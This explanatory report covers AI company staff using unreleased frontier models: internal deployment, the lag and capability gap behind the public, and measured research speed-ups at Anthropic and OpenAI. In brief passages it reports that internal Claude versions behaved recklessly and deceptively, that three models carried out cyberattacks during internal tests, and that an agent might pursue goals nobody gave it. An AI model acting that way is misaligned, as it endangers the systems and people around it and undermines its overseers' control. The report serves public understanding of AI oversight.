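# AI company staff as the first users of unreleased frontier models

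## Who uses a frontier model first, and on what terms?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. A small number of companies build such models, and their own employees are usually the first to do real work with them. Customers get access weeks or months later, or sometimes never, if the company keeps the model for itself. A model is unreleased until customers or the public can use it.

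In the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff were finishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and asked the model to review a near-final draft of one section. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and the tests the developer ran on it. According to the personal blog rentierdigital, the model had access to most of the company's internal channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, and could direct other AI agents to work on particular points. It commented on two matters, and Anthropic printed the review word for word in the published card. An outsider could not have repeated the exercise because they had access to neither the model nor the channels.

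### From training to release

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes several of the steps the model went through, which makes it a convenient example. The process starts with training, when only the people running it can reach the model. Along the way they save copies, called snapshots. Each is a working model that staff can question, test or give a task while training continues, though a later snapshot will probably do better. Anthropic also hires workers through outside data platforms to compare answers, check safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, so some of the first people to use a model may not be employees.

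Limited testing by staff comes next. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before opening a model to widespread internal use. The reviewers examined the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends) to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic made the first early version available internally on February 24, 2026, after the review.

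A company decides for itself how widely to open an unreleased model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes three possibilities, in which access goes to the whole company, perhaps with contractors, to selected teams, or to a few leaders. Stix and colleagues could not tell from public information whether companies widen internal access in steps, as they often do with customers. At Anthropic, use became broad. The company's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says staff often gave the model "greater affordances" (tools and permissions to act with) than earlier models and checked in with it less often. Affordances matter most for an agent, a model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser, instead of only answering questions.

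Outside testers also get access before release, but on much narrower terms. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had ten business days of access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR's observations of the next version, Mythos 5.2, date from September 23, and the model came out on November 9 (METR, 2026).

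Evaluators have since gained access closer to that of staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

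Selected partners get access after the testers and may use the model for their own work. For example, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to cybersecurity work.

For its later models, Anthropic has combined the partner stage with the public one by releasing a single underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Claude Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

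Staff sometimes use models that their company has no plans to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", more capable than anything it then sold, which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. Earlier, OpenAI also used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, as Stix and colleagues noted.

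### What counts as internal deployment

The stage at which staff put a model to work is called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use almost the same words but also distinguish internal deployment from development. People are still building the system during development, whereas an internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value, but only for the organisation that made it.

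Deployment therefore differs from testing in how people use the output. Suppose an engineer has a snapshot solve problems with known answers. This is a test, because the company learns something about the snapshot and discards the solutions. If the engineer then has the same snapshot repair a fault in the company's billing software and keeps the repair, internal deployment has begun, even though the model has not changed.

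In practice, testing and use overlap. Stix and colleagues point out that developers may discover a model's abilities largely by using it at work ("dogfooding"), in which case a task can double as a test. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems tend to change continuously, since no customer needs a stable version. A given model may therefore have no single day on which it entered service. Mythos Preview is easier to date than most because Anthropic published the day it opened the first early version to staff.

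Both definitions require a model to be deployed "exclusively" within the company, so Mythos Preview's deployment stopped being internal once partner organisations had access, even though the public still could not use it. Outside evaluators are harder to classify. Their access might be enough to break the exclusivity, but they examine the model and do not run a business on it. For the question of who benefits first, the most useful definition of internal deployment is the narrow one, which is making a model available for real work only within the company that built it, though statutes define the boundary in different ways.

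### How the staff version can differ from the product

An employee and a customer can use quite different versions of the same underlying model, which may differ, for example, in what they refuse. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These are useful for testing because a refusal to answer a question about weapons gives little indication of whether the model could answer it. Anthropic used a helpful-only version in some of its risk evaluations of Mythos Preview.

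It is less clear how many employees work without safeguards day to day. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only models internally for research and development. Stix and colleagues also describe weaker internal safeguards, but call this speculative because outsiders lack insight into company practice. A later disclosure gives some support to this concern, though it involves contractors rather than staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on those conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

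The second difference is what the model can access. A customer may give an agent access to a codebase, but only the customer's own. Kwon and Casper explain that a model used inside the developer may read the company's proprietary code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other internal AI systems. Staff may also be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request and set how the model behaves. The Slack access in the Mythos Preview review is a modest example. That review depended heavily on the company's private record of its own discussions, which a customer with an identical model would have lacked.

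A third difference between employees and customers is computing power. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A customer who wants a hundred agents to work through a weekend has to pay for every token, while an employee works for the company that controls the computers. Stix and colleagues describe companies giving staff who train and run models access to massive computing clusters, and they think it reasonable to assume that a model helping to train its successor would receive a large share. This is an inference about budgets, not a measurement. If it is right, employees can try more approaches to a problem, and run each for longer, than most customers could afford.

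### Why staff go first

The usual argument for having employees use a model first is that somebody has to find its faults, and employees are close at hand when something breaks. Mythos Preview supports this argument fairly well. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, during monitored use by staff. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved, although not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

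Staff use also helps a company measure a model's abilities. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so those tests could not measure how much further its abilities went. The company relied partly on reports from internal users, which it described as inherently subjective. In March 2026, before announcing the model, it asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview raised their output. The Decoder reported that the median answer was fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

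The remaining reason is to allow time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release while it worked on protections for later models. Similarly, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and used the prototype for safety research before making the system public in early 2024.

All of this assumes that a model is fairly safe as long as only staff can use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed that assumption in January 2025. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, METR argued, because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act as an agent pursuing goals that nobody gave it. METR wanted companies to keep testing before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities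 earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

Later events have strengthened METR's argument. By August 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the breaches, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview partly met METR's request, but the behaviour that most worried Anthropic came up in long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a day. Staff find such faults by running into them as they use the model, and the people affected may work elsewhere.

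### Three kinds of benefit

Early use also has benefits, which do not all go to the same people. A company advantage is a benefit to the developer, such as a faster product or cheaper research. Before releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had its engineers use them to complete software migrations, which move a program from one technical foundation to another. Anthropic says these migrations would otherwise have been infeasible. The advantage can compound when staff use a model to help build the next one. For instance, staff use Model 2 to generate training data.

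Employees gain a professional advantage through their jobs. During the same testing period, the 5.2 models solved two open problems in black hole physics. A researcher who publishes such a result gains a paper and some reputation, and keeps both after leaving the company.

Private gain is what an employee gets outside the job, such as trading profit, a prize or a side business. An employee might use an unreleased model to choose shares for a personal account, for example. Stix and colleagues discuss private gain only as a hypothetical, imagining a "rogue employee" who uses a new system for private ends, or one who rewrites the system prompt so that the model always acts in that employee's interest.

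A rule that deals with one of these benefits can easily miss the others. If a company banned its staff from trading with the help of unreleased models, the ban would cover the employee with the share account. It would not cover the physicist, who has traded nothing, or the company, whose engineers finished the migration as part of their ordinary work. A duty to name the model in every scientific paper would let readers judge how the physicist reached the result, but it would have no effect on a trade that nobody publishes. If a regulator required companies to release each model within a month of adopting it internally, the company's advantage would shrink, but the employee would still have plenty of time to buy shares.

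A single piece of work can also bring benefits. If an employee uses an unreleased model to solve a mathematical problem that carries a cash prize, the company gets publicity for its model, and the employee gets a publication and possibly the money. Making the employee return the prize would remove the private gain but not change the authorship. Requiring the paper to name the model would let other mathematicians know it was used, but they still could not have used it to compete for the prize.

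## How far ahead of the public are the models that staff use?

Those other mathematicians remain at a disadvantage until they can use a model as good as the employee's. Two quantities describe how far behind they are. The lag is the time between when staff first use a model broadly and when the company releases it to the public. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public model on a given day. A short lag during fast progress can put outsiders at a greater disadvantage than a long lag during slow progress.

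### Dated lags

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest timeline. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's test scores, reports that staff had been using early versions since February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement on April 7. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing then got access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

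Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By then, staff had been using a model of that class for fifteen weeks. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

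The dates for other models are less precise, because companies seldom publish the day staff began using a model. The earliest dates for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 come from METR's tests.

| Model | Starting date, and what it marks | End date, and what it marks | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022, internal use at OpenAI | March 2023, public release | About six months | Stix and colleagues |
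| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, first early version open to staff | April 7, 2026, announcement and partner access | Six weeks to partners, no public release | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | February 24, 2026, staff use of Mythos Preview, a different model of the same class | June 9, 2026, public release | Fifteen weeks for the class | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mid-August 2026 at the latest, start of METR's ten business days of access | September 1, 2026, METR's published summary | At least two weeks | METR |
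| Claude Mythos 5.2 | September 23, 2026, METR's observations | November 9, 2026, release | At least 47 days | METR |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026 at the latest, heavy staff use | None planned at the time | Open-ended | Axios |

The figures for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are minimums for how long a working version existed inside the company. They are also minimums for the lag if staff began using the models no later than METR did, which seems likely. METR notes that the 5.2 snapshot is called "Model 3 Early" in its November assessment of Anthropic, which dates snapshots by when most employees could use them. All but one of the rows concern Anthropic, so the table describes that company's recent practice much better than the industry's.

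### A scale for capability

Measuring the capability gap between public and internal models requires a scale that covers both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI.

Both rest on item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which candidates answer different questions. In a standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

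score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. This places a model on the scale even if nobody has run it on every benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with one of Epoch's.

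*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on February 5, 2026, at about 153 points on AECI and Mythos Preview at about 161, with both scores read by eye from Anthropic's graph. According to the same analysis, Anthropic's models improved by about 15.5 points a year until late 2025, so gaining eight points took around six months. If the February version of Mythos Preview already scored close to the final one, Anthropic's staff spent the following weeks with a model that was about six months ahead of the company's public one, measured at that earlier rate of progress.

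### Brinton's calculation

METR's November 2026 assessment charts AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and its internal snapshots. Jacob Brinton used the chart to estimate the average gap between them in *If it's not safe for the public*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 24. He explains that the chart places each internal snapshot at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them." He compared internal and public capabilities day by day, starting in late February with the early version of Mythos Preview and ending in late September with a snapshot called Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 when he accounts for the period in which the public lost access to Fable, and another variant gives 4.5.

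Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that followed Mythos Preview, provide a rough check on Brinton's average. Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the trend line of its earlier models and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The gap of about 4.8 points is close to Brinton's average, though it covers only one part of his period.

The calculation has several weak points. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so METR's chart depends on performance data that Anthropic supplied. The scores are also uncertain. On Epoch's public index, the 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 model is more than 3 points wide (145.3 to 148.5), and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) describes the error bars on METR's chart as very big. An average over seven months is more trustworthy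 than the gap on any one day, but a figure of 5 could easily be 4 or 6.

The chart covers only Anthropic's models, but the public can also use models from OpenAI, Google and others. On days when a competitor sold something better than Anthropic's best public model, the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public was smaller than the chart shows. The chart may also understate the head start of some staff, because it counts from when "most" employees had access, and a small team may have had a snapshot well before then.

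### From points to months

If progress is steady, the two quantities are related by a simple formula:

capability gap = lag × pace of progress

Suppose staff get each model two months before the public. If models improve by 15 points a year, staff are 2.5 points ahead. If the pace doubles to 30 points a year and the delay stays at two months, their lead doubles to 5 points, which would have taken four months at the old pace.

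This is roughly what seems to have happened at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay, a LessWrong user who had an AI model redraw the chart in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that pace, Brinton's 5 points take about two months, compared with about four at the old pace. Brinton's lower and higher variants take eight and ten weeks at the current pace.

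METR's confidence interval widens this to between six and twelve weeks. Bot Mutiny also lists a broader range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, for METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis. At the bottom of that range, a 5-point gap would amount to about three and a half months, because the public takes longer to close the same gap when progress is slower.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that the acceleration shows only when internal models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes him and partly agrees, because the data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos Preview. But according to Mowshowitz, adding the internal snapshots raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, which changes the conversion above by about a week. The public can therefore estimate the pace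 fairly well, but the lag is harder to estimate because it depends on dates that only the company knows.

By the same formula, GPT-4's six months may have mattered less than they appear to. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4, advanced by about 6 points a year on its public index, or about 3 points in six months. Mythos 5.2 was inside Anthropic for at least 47 days before release, which is nearly 4 points at 29 points a year. The two indices use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but 47 days in 2026 seem to have put staff at least as far ahead of the public as six months did in 2022.

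### Has the lag itself grown?

One could reply that little has changed. Companies have always used models before selling them, the public still waits between a few weeks and three months, and people using the best public model are never far behind.

The chart partly supports this. dprkay noticed that two internal snapshots, Model 3 Early and Model 2 (also the name of a model Anthropic disclosed in August), have the same dates as public models. They score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those models, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Given the error bars, the difference might not be real.

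This is compatible with Brinton's larger average, because real progress comes in steps. The gap is widest when staff have a much better model that the public doesn't have yet, as in March 2026, and it shrinks when the company releases something new. A comparison on a release date measures the gap at its smallest, while an average over seven months also covers the time between releases. The average is therefore a better measure of how far behind the public usually is.

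Even so, Brinton's 5 points convert to about two months, well within the reply's range. The recent lags of known length mostly fit too, with the fifteen weeks before Fable 5 a moderate exception. So "a few weeks to three months" is a fair description for models that Anthropic does release, though longer waits are not new, as GPT-4 shows.

The pace of improvement may not keep rising either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI in response to METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's pace also doubled in late 2025, which nostalgebraist says is visible in the ordinary ECI. If Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later, its pace may have doubled once and then settled.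 A constant lag would then produce a constant gap, about twice as large as before.

The reply does not hold for models that the public never gets, such as Mythos Preview and, if Anthropic keeps to its plans, Model 2. For these models, the gap between staff and public access cannot be measured in weeks. The public may get a later model that is as capable, as it did with Fable 5, but only if the company decides to sell one.

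### The same model with a larger budget

Releasing a model closes the capability gap that AECI measures, because everyone can then use the same underlying model, but staff still have more computing power. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Wildeford guessed that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. He gave no calculation, and his wording suggests an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

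OpenAI's published spending offers a way to check Wildeford's guess. According to dprkay's reading of a graph from the company, the researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by August 15, 2026, about double the figure five weeks earlier. That comes to $150,000 over twenty working days, which is 7,500 times the budget of somebody who spends $20 a month on AI. Wildeford's guess is therefore about right for the gap between a casual user and a heavy one at OpenAI.

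It is far too high for a comparison with a well-funded business. A bank or drug company could spend $7,500 a day on each of its researchers and buy the same number of tokens, so the remaining difference is cost. The $7,500 is probably at list prices, and dprkay supposes that the real cost to OpenAI might be a tenth of that. If so, a dollar buys ten times as much AI inside the company as outside it. The ratio is a guess, but some advantage of this kind must exist whenever a developer sells access for more than it costs to provide.

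How much the extra computing helps depends on the work. An employee who wants a letter rewritten gains almost nothing from a thousand attempts. For a proof or a program that a computer can check, a thousand attempts may succeed where one fails, and the employee can keep only the one that works. The advantage is therefore largest in work where models are already strongest, and it continues after the public gets the model.

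### Reports of much stronger models

The AECI figures suggest a moderate gap, but a November 2026 report by the news site Axios suggests a larger one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources who, according to Mills, are familiar with the companies' internal debates.

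With so many sources, the claim is unlikely to be one person's exaggeration. But the article gives no score or date for "far more powerful". Many of the sources also worried that executives would release the models too soon, which gave them a reason to stress how strong the models were. When Axios asked both companies questions, OpenAI's spokesperson described new safety requirements and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither confirmed or denied the size of the gap in the replies Mills reports.

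The public evidence in the article is mathematical. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the internal models are very strong, but they are less useful for measuring the models' lead over public ones. The results depend on computing power as well as the model, and nobody has reported giving a public model the same problems with the same amount of computing power.

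Brinton's average and the Axios report may both be accurate, because they describe different periods. Brinton's calculation stops in late September, when Model 4 had just reached most employees. dprkay thought Model 4 was probably from the Mythos line because it scored so well. If neither company had released anything comparable by late November, the gap then would have been well above the average for the year.

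Mills also reports a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Under such a policy, the lag would have no upper limit, and the capability gap would depend on how much the companies improved their public products. If those products did not improve while internal models kept gaining 29 AECI points a year, the gap would grow by about 5 points every two months.

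## How much do unreleased models speed up coding and AI research?

A developer that reserves its best models for staff gives up the revenue from selling them, so the policy makes commercial sense mainly if those models speed up the developer's own work. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The published multiples range from 1.4 to 56, largely because some measure how much AI the staff use, some measure what staff produce or how much faster they feel they work, and others measure how quickly the company's models improve.

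### Agent time, spending and finished tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median person in the organisation, counting managers and the people who build its infrastructure, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

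The 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread across agents that work in parallel and sometimes start other agents. An agent that spends six hours failing to find a fault adds more to the total than one that finds it in ten minutes. The figure is good evidence that researchers have delegated a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work was useful.

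Spending is a weak measure of speedup for much the same reason. In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) put the median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, in its research department at 56 times the level of the previous November. Research did not become 56 times faster in those seven months. Over the same period, use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. By November 2026, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the heaviest users up to $23,000, as Udinmwen noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

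The November report is more relevant to the question because it also covers finished work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents improved by more than the figures suggest if researchers delegated more ambitious tasks in October than in March, but by less if researchers just learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

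A success rate also has to be converted into a speed-up, which takes some assumptions. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would take her three hours each, 30 hours in all. She gives them all to agents and spends half an hour on each, writing instructions and checking the result. At a success rate of 46%, she saves 13.8 hours of work and spends 5 on supervision, so the batch takes her 21.2 hours and she is about 1.4 times as fast. At March's rate of 23%, the batch takes 28.1 hours, which is hardly worth the trouble. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn a marginal tool into a useful one, but the gain is still far smaller than one might infer from the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays.

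Longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The company also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates suggest that this human direction is important.

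Some of the benefit doesn't show up in these numbers. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period. The company expects overall progress to be slower than these measures imply, because the hardest work to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

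### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has relied more on asking its employees, whose estimates of their own gains have risen steeply. These estimates are easier to compare as multiples of a person's output without AI, where a gain of 152% is about 2.5 times that output.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Reported effect | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 staff | Claude models of the time | Gain of about 50% | 1.5 |
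| By February 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean gain of 152% | 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 staff | Claude Mythos Preview, unreleased | Median output fourfold | 4 |
| October 2026 | Staff voting in Slack polls | Most capable internal model | About 12 times faster on average | 12 |

The last row comes from METR's investigation. Staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the model made them at their own work, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

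Anthropic had used the Opus 4.6 survey in a February 2026 risk report to support its conclusion that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had already argued in May that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic published only a summary of the survey, so outsiders could not check the individual answers.

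METR was assessing the survey as evidence about risk, but most of its objections also apply to the 152% figure. With 16 respondents, one very high answer can raise the mean a lot. For example, if fifteen people each reported a gain of 100% and one reported 932%, the mean would be 152%. The March survey was less affected by this because it had eight times as many respondents and Anthropic used the median.

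A larger sample does not help if people misjudge their own speed. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed developers up. But it also found that METR's controlled trials had become unreliable, because they need people who will do some of their work without AI, which is a lot to ask of somebody who now delegates most of it.

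The meaning of "four times the output" is also unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a demanding interpretation, in which AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely. Respondents may have meant something more modest, such as finishing four times as many pieces of work, including some they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

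Anthropic's figures for code do not rely on opinion. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. In May, it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months.

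Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An agent may write 400 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50. People also build things they would once have skipped, such as a small tool for a single experiment, now that code takes less effort to write. Such a tool has some value, but probably less than the average program an engineer wrote by hand in 2023.

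In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a different kind of measure, which tracks how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from zero in February, with people only supervising and giving high-level direction. This is stronger evidence of a change in how people work than a count of lines of code, but a quarter of the tasks might be much more or much less than a quarter of the work.

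### Why an eightfold rise in code does not make research eight times faster

Coding is only part of research. Somebody has to decide what to try, wait for an experiment to run and work out what the result means. If AI speeds up one part and leaves the others alone, the whole speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

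If a project takes 80 hours, half of them spent coding, and coding becomes eight times faster, the 40 hours of coding shrink to 5. The other 40 hours don't change, so the project now takes 45 hours, and the overall speed-up is 80/45, or about 1.8. Coding is now only a ninth of the work, so speeding it up further would save little. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 40 hours, and the speed-up would be 2.

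The table shows the overall speed-up for several values of p and s. The four-times column matches the March survey, the eight-times column matches the code figures, and the twelve-times column matches the October polls.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 8 times faster | 12 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
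| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Widening the range of work AI can do matters more for overall speed than making it faster at what it already does. An AI that quadruples the speed of 80% of the work saves more time than one that makes half of the work instantaneous. The 79% success rate of OpenAI's agents at monitoring training runs may therefore matter more than another rise in lines of code, since agents now do much of the monitoring that people had to do. But high-level planning still made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

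The formula can both understate and overstate the speedup. It assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. Brinsa cites an Anthropic researcher, whom METR interviewed, as saying that staff used to skip some experiments because the coding alone could take up to two days, but now test many more ideas with help from AI. The formula leaves out the gain from those extra experiments. It also leaves out the extra demand for computing power. If ten researchers each have five times as many experiments to run on the same machines, they will wait longer for a turn, so the time they spend outside coding will grow.

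### METR's estimate for Anthropic

One way around these difficulties is to look at how quickly the company's models improve, rather than at how people spend their time. METR took this approach at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

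The central measurement is the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of AECI scores since October 2025. As Brinsa points out, its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. That assumption about difficulty accounts for the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The formula gives an acceleration of 1.4 if AI makes 30% of the work eight times faster. An acceleration of 1.9 would require AI to speed up most of the research process, or to make half of it nineteen times faster.

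Drawing on more than the index, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of their reasoning depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

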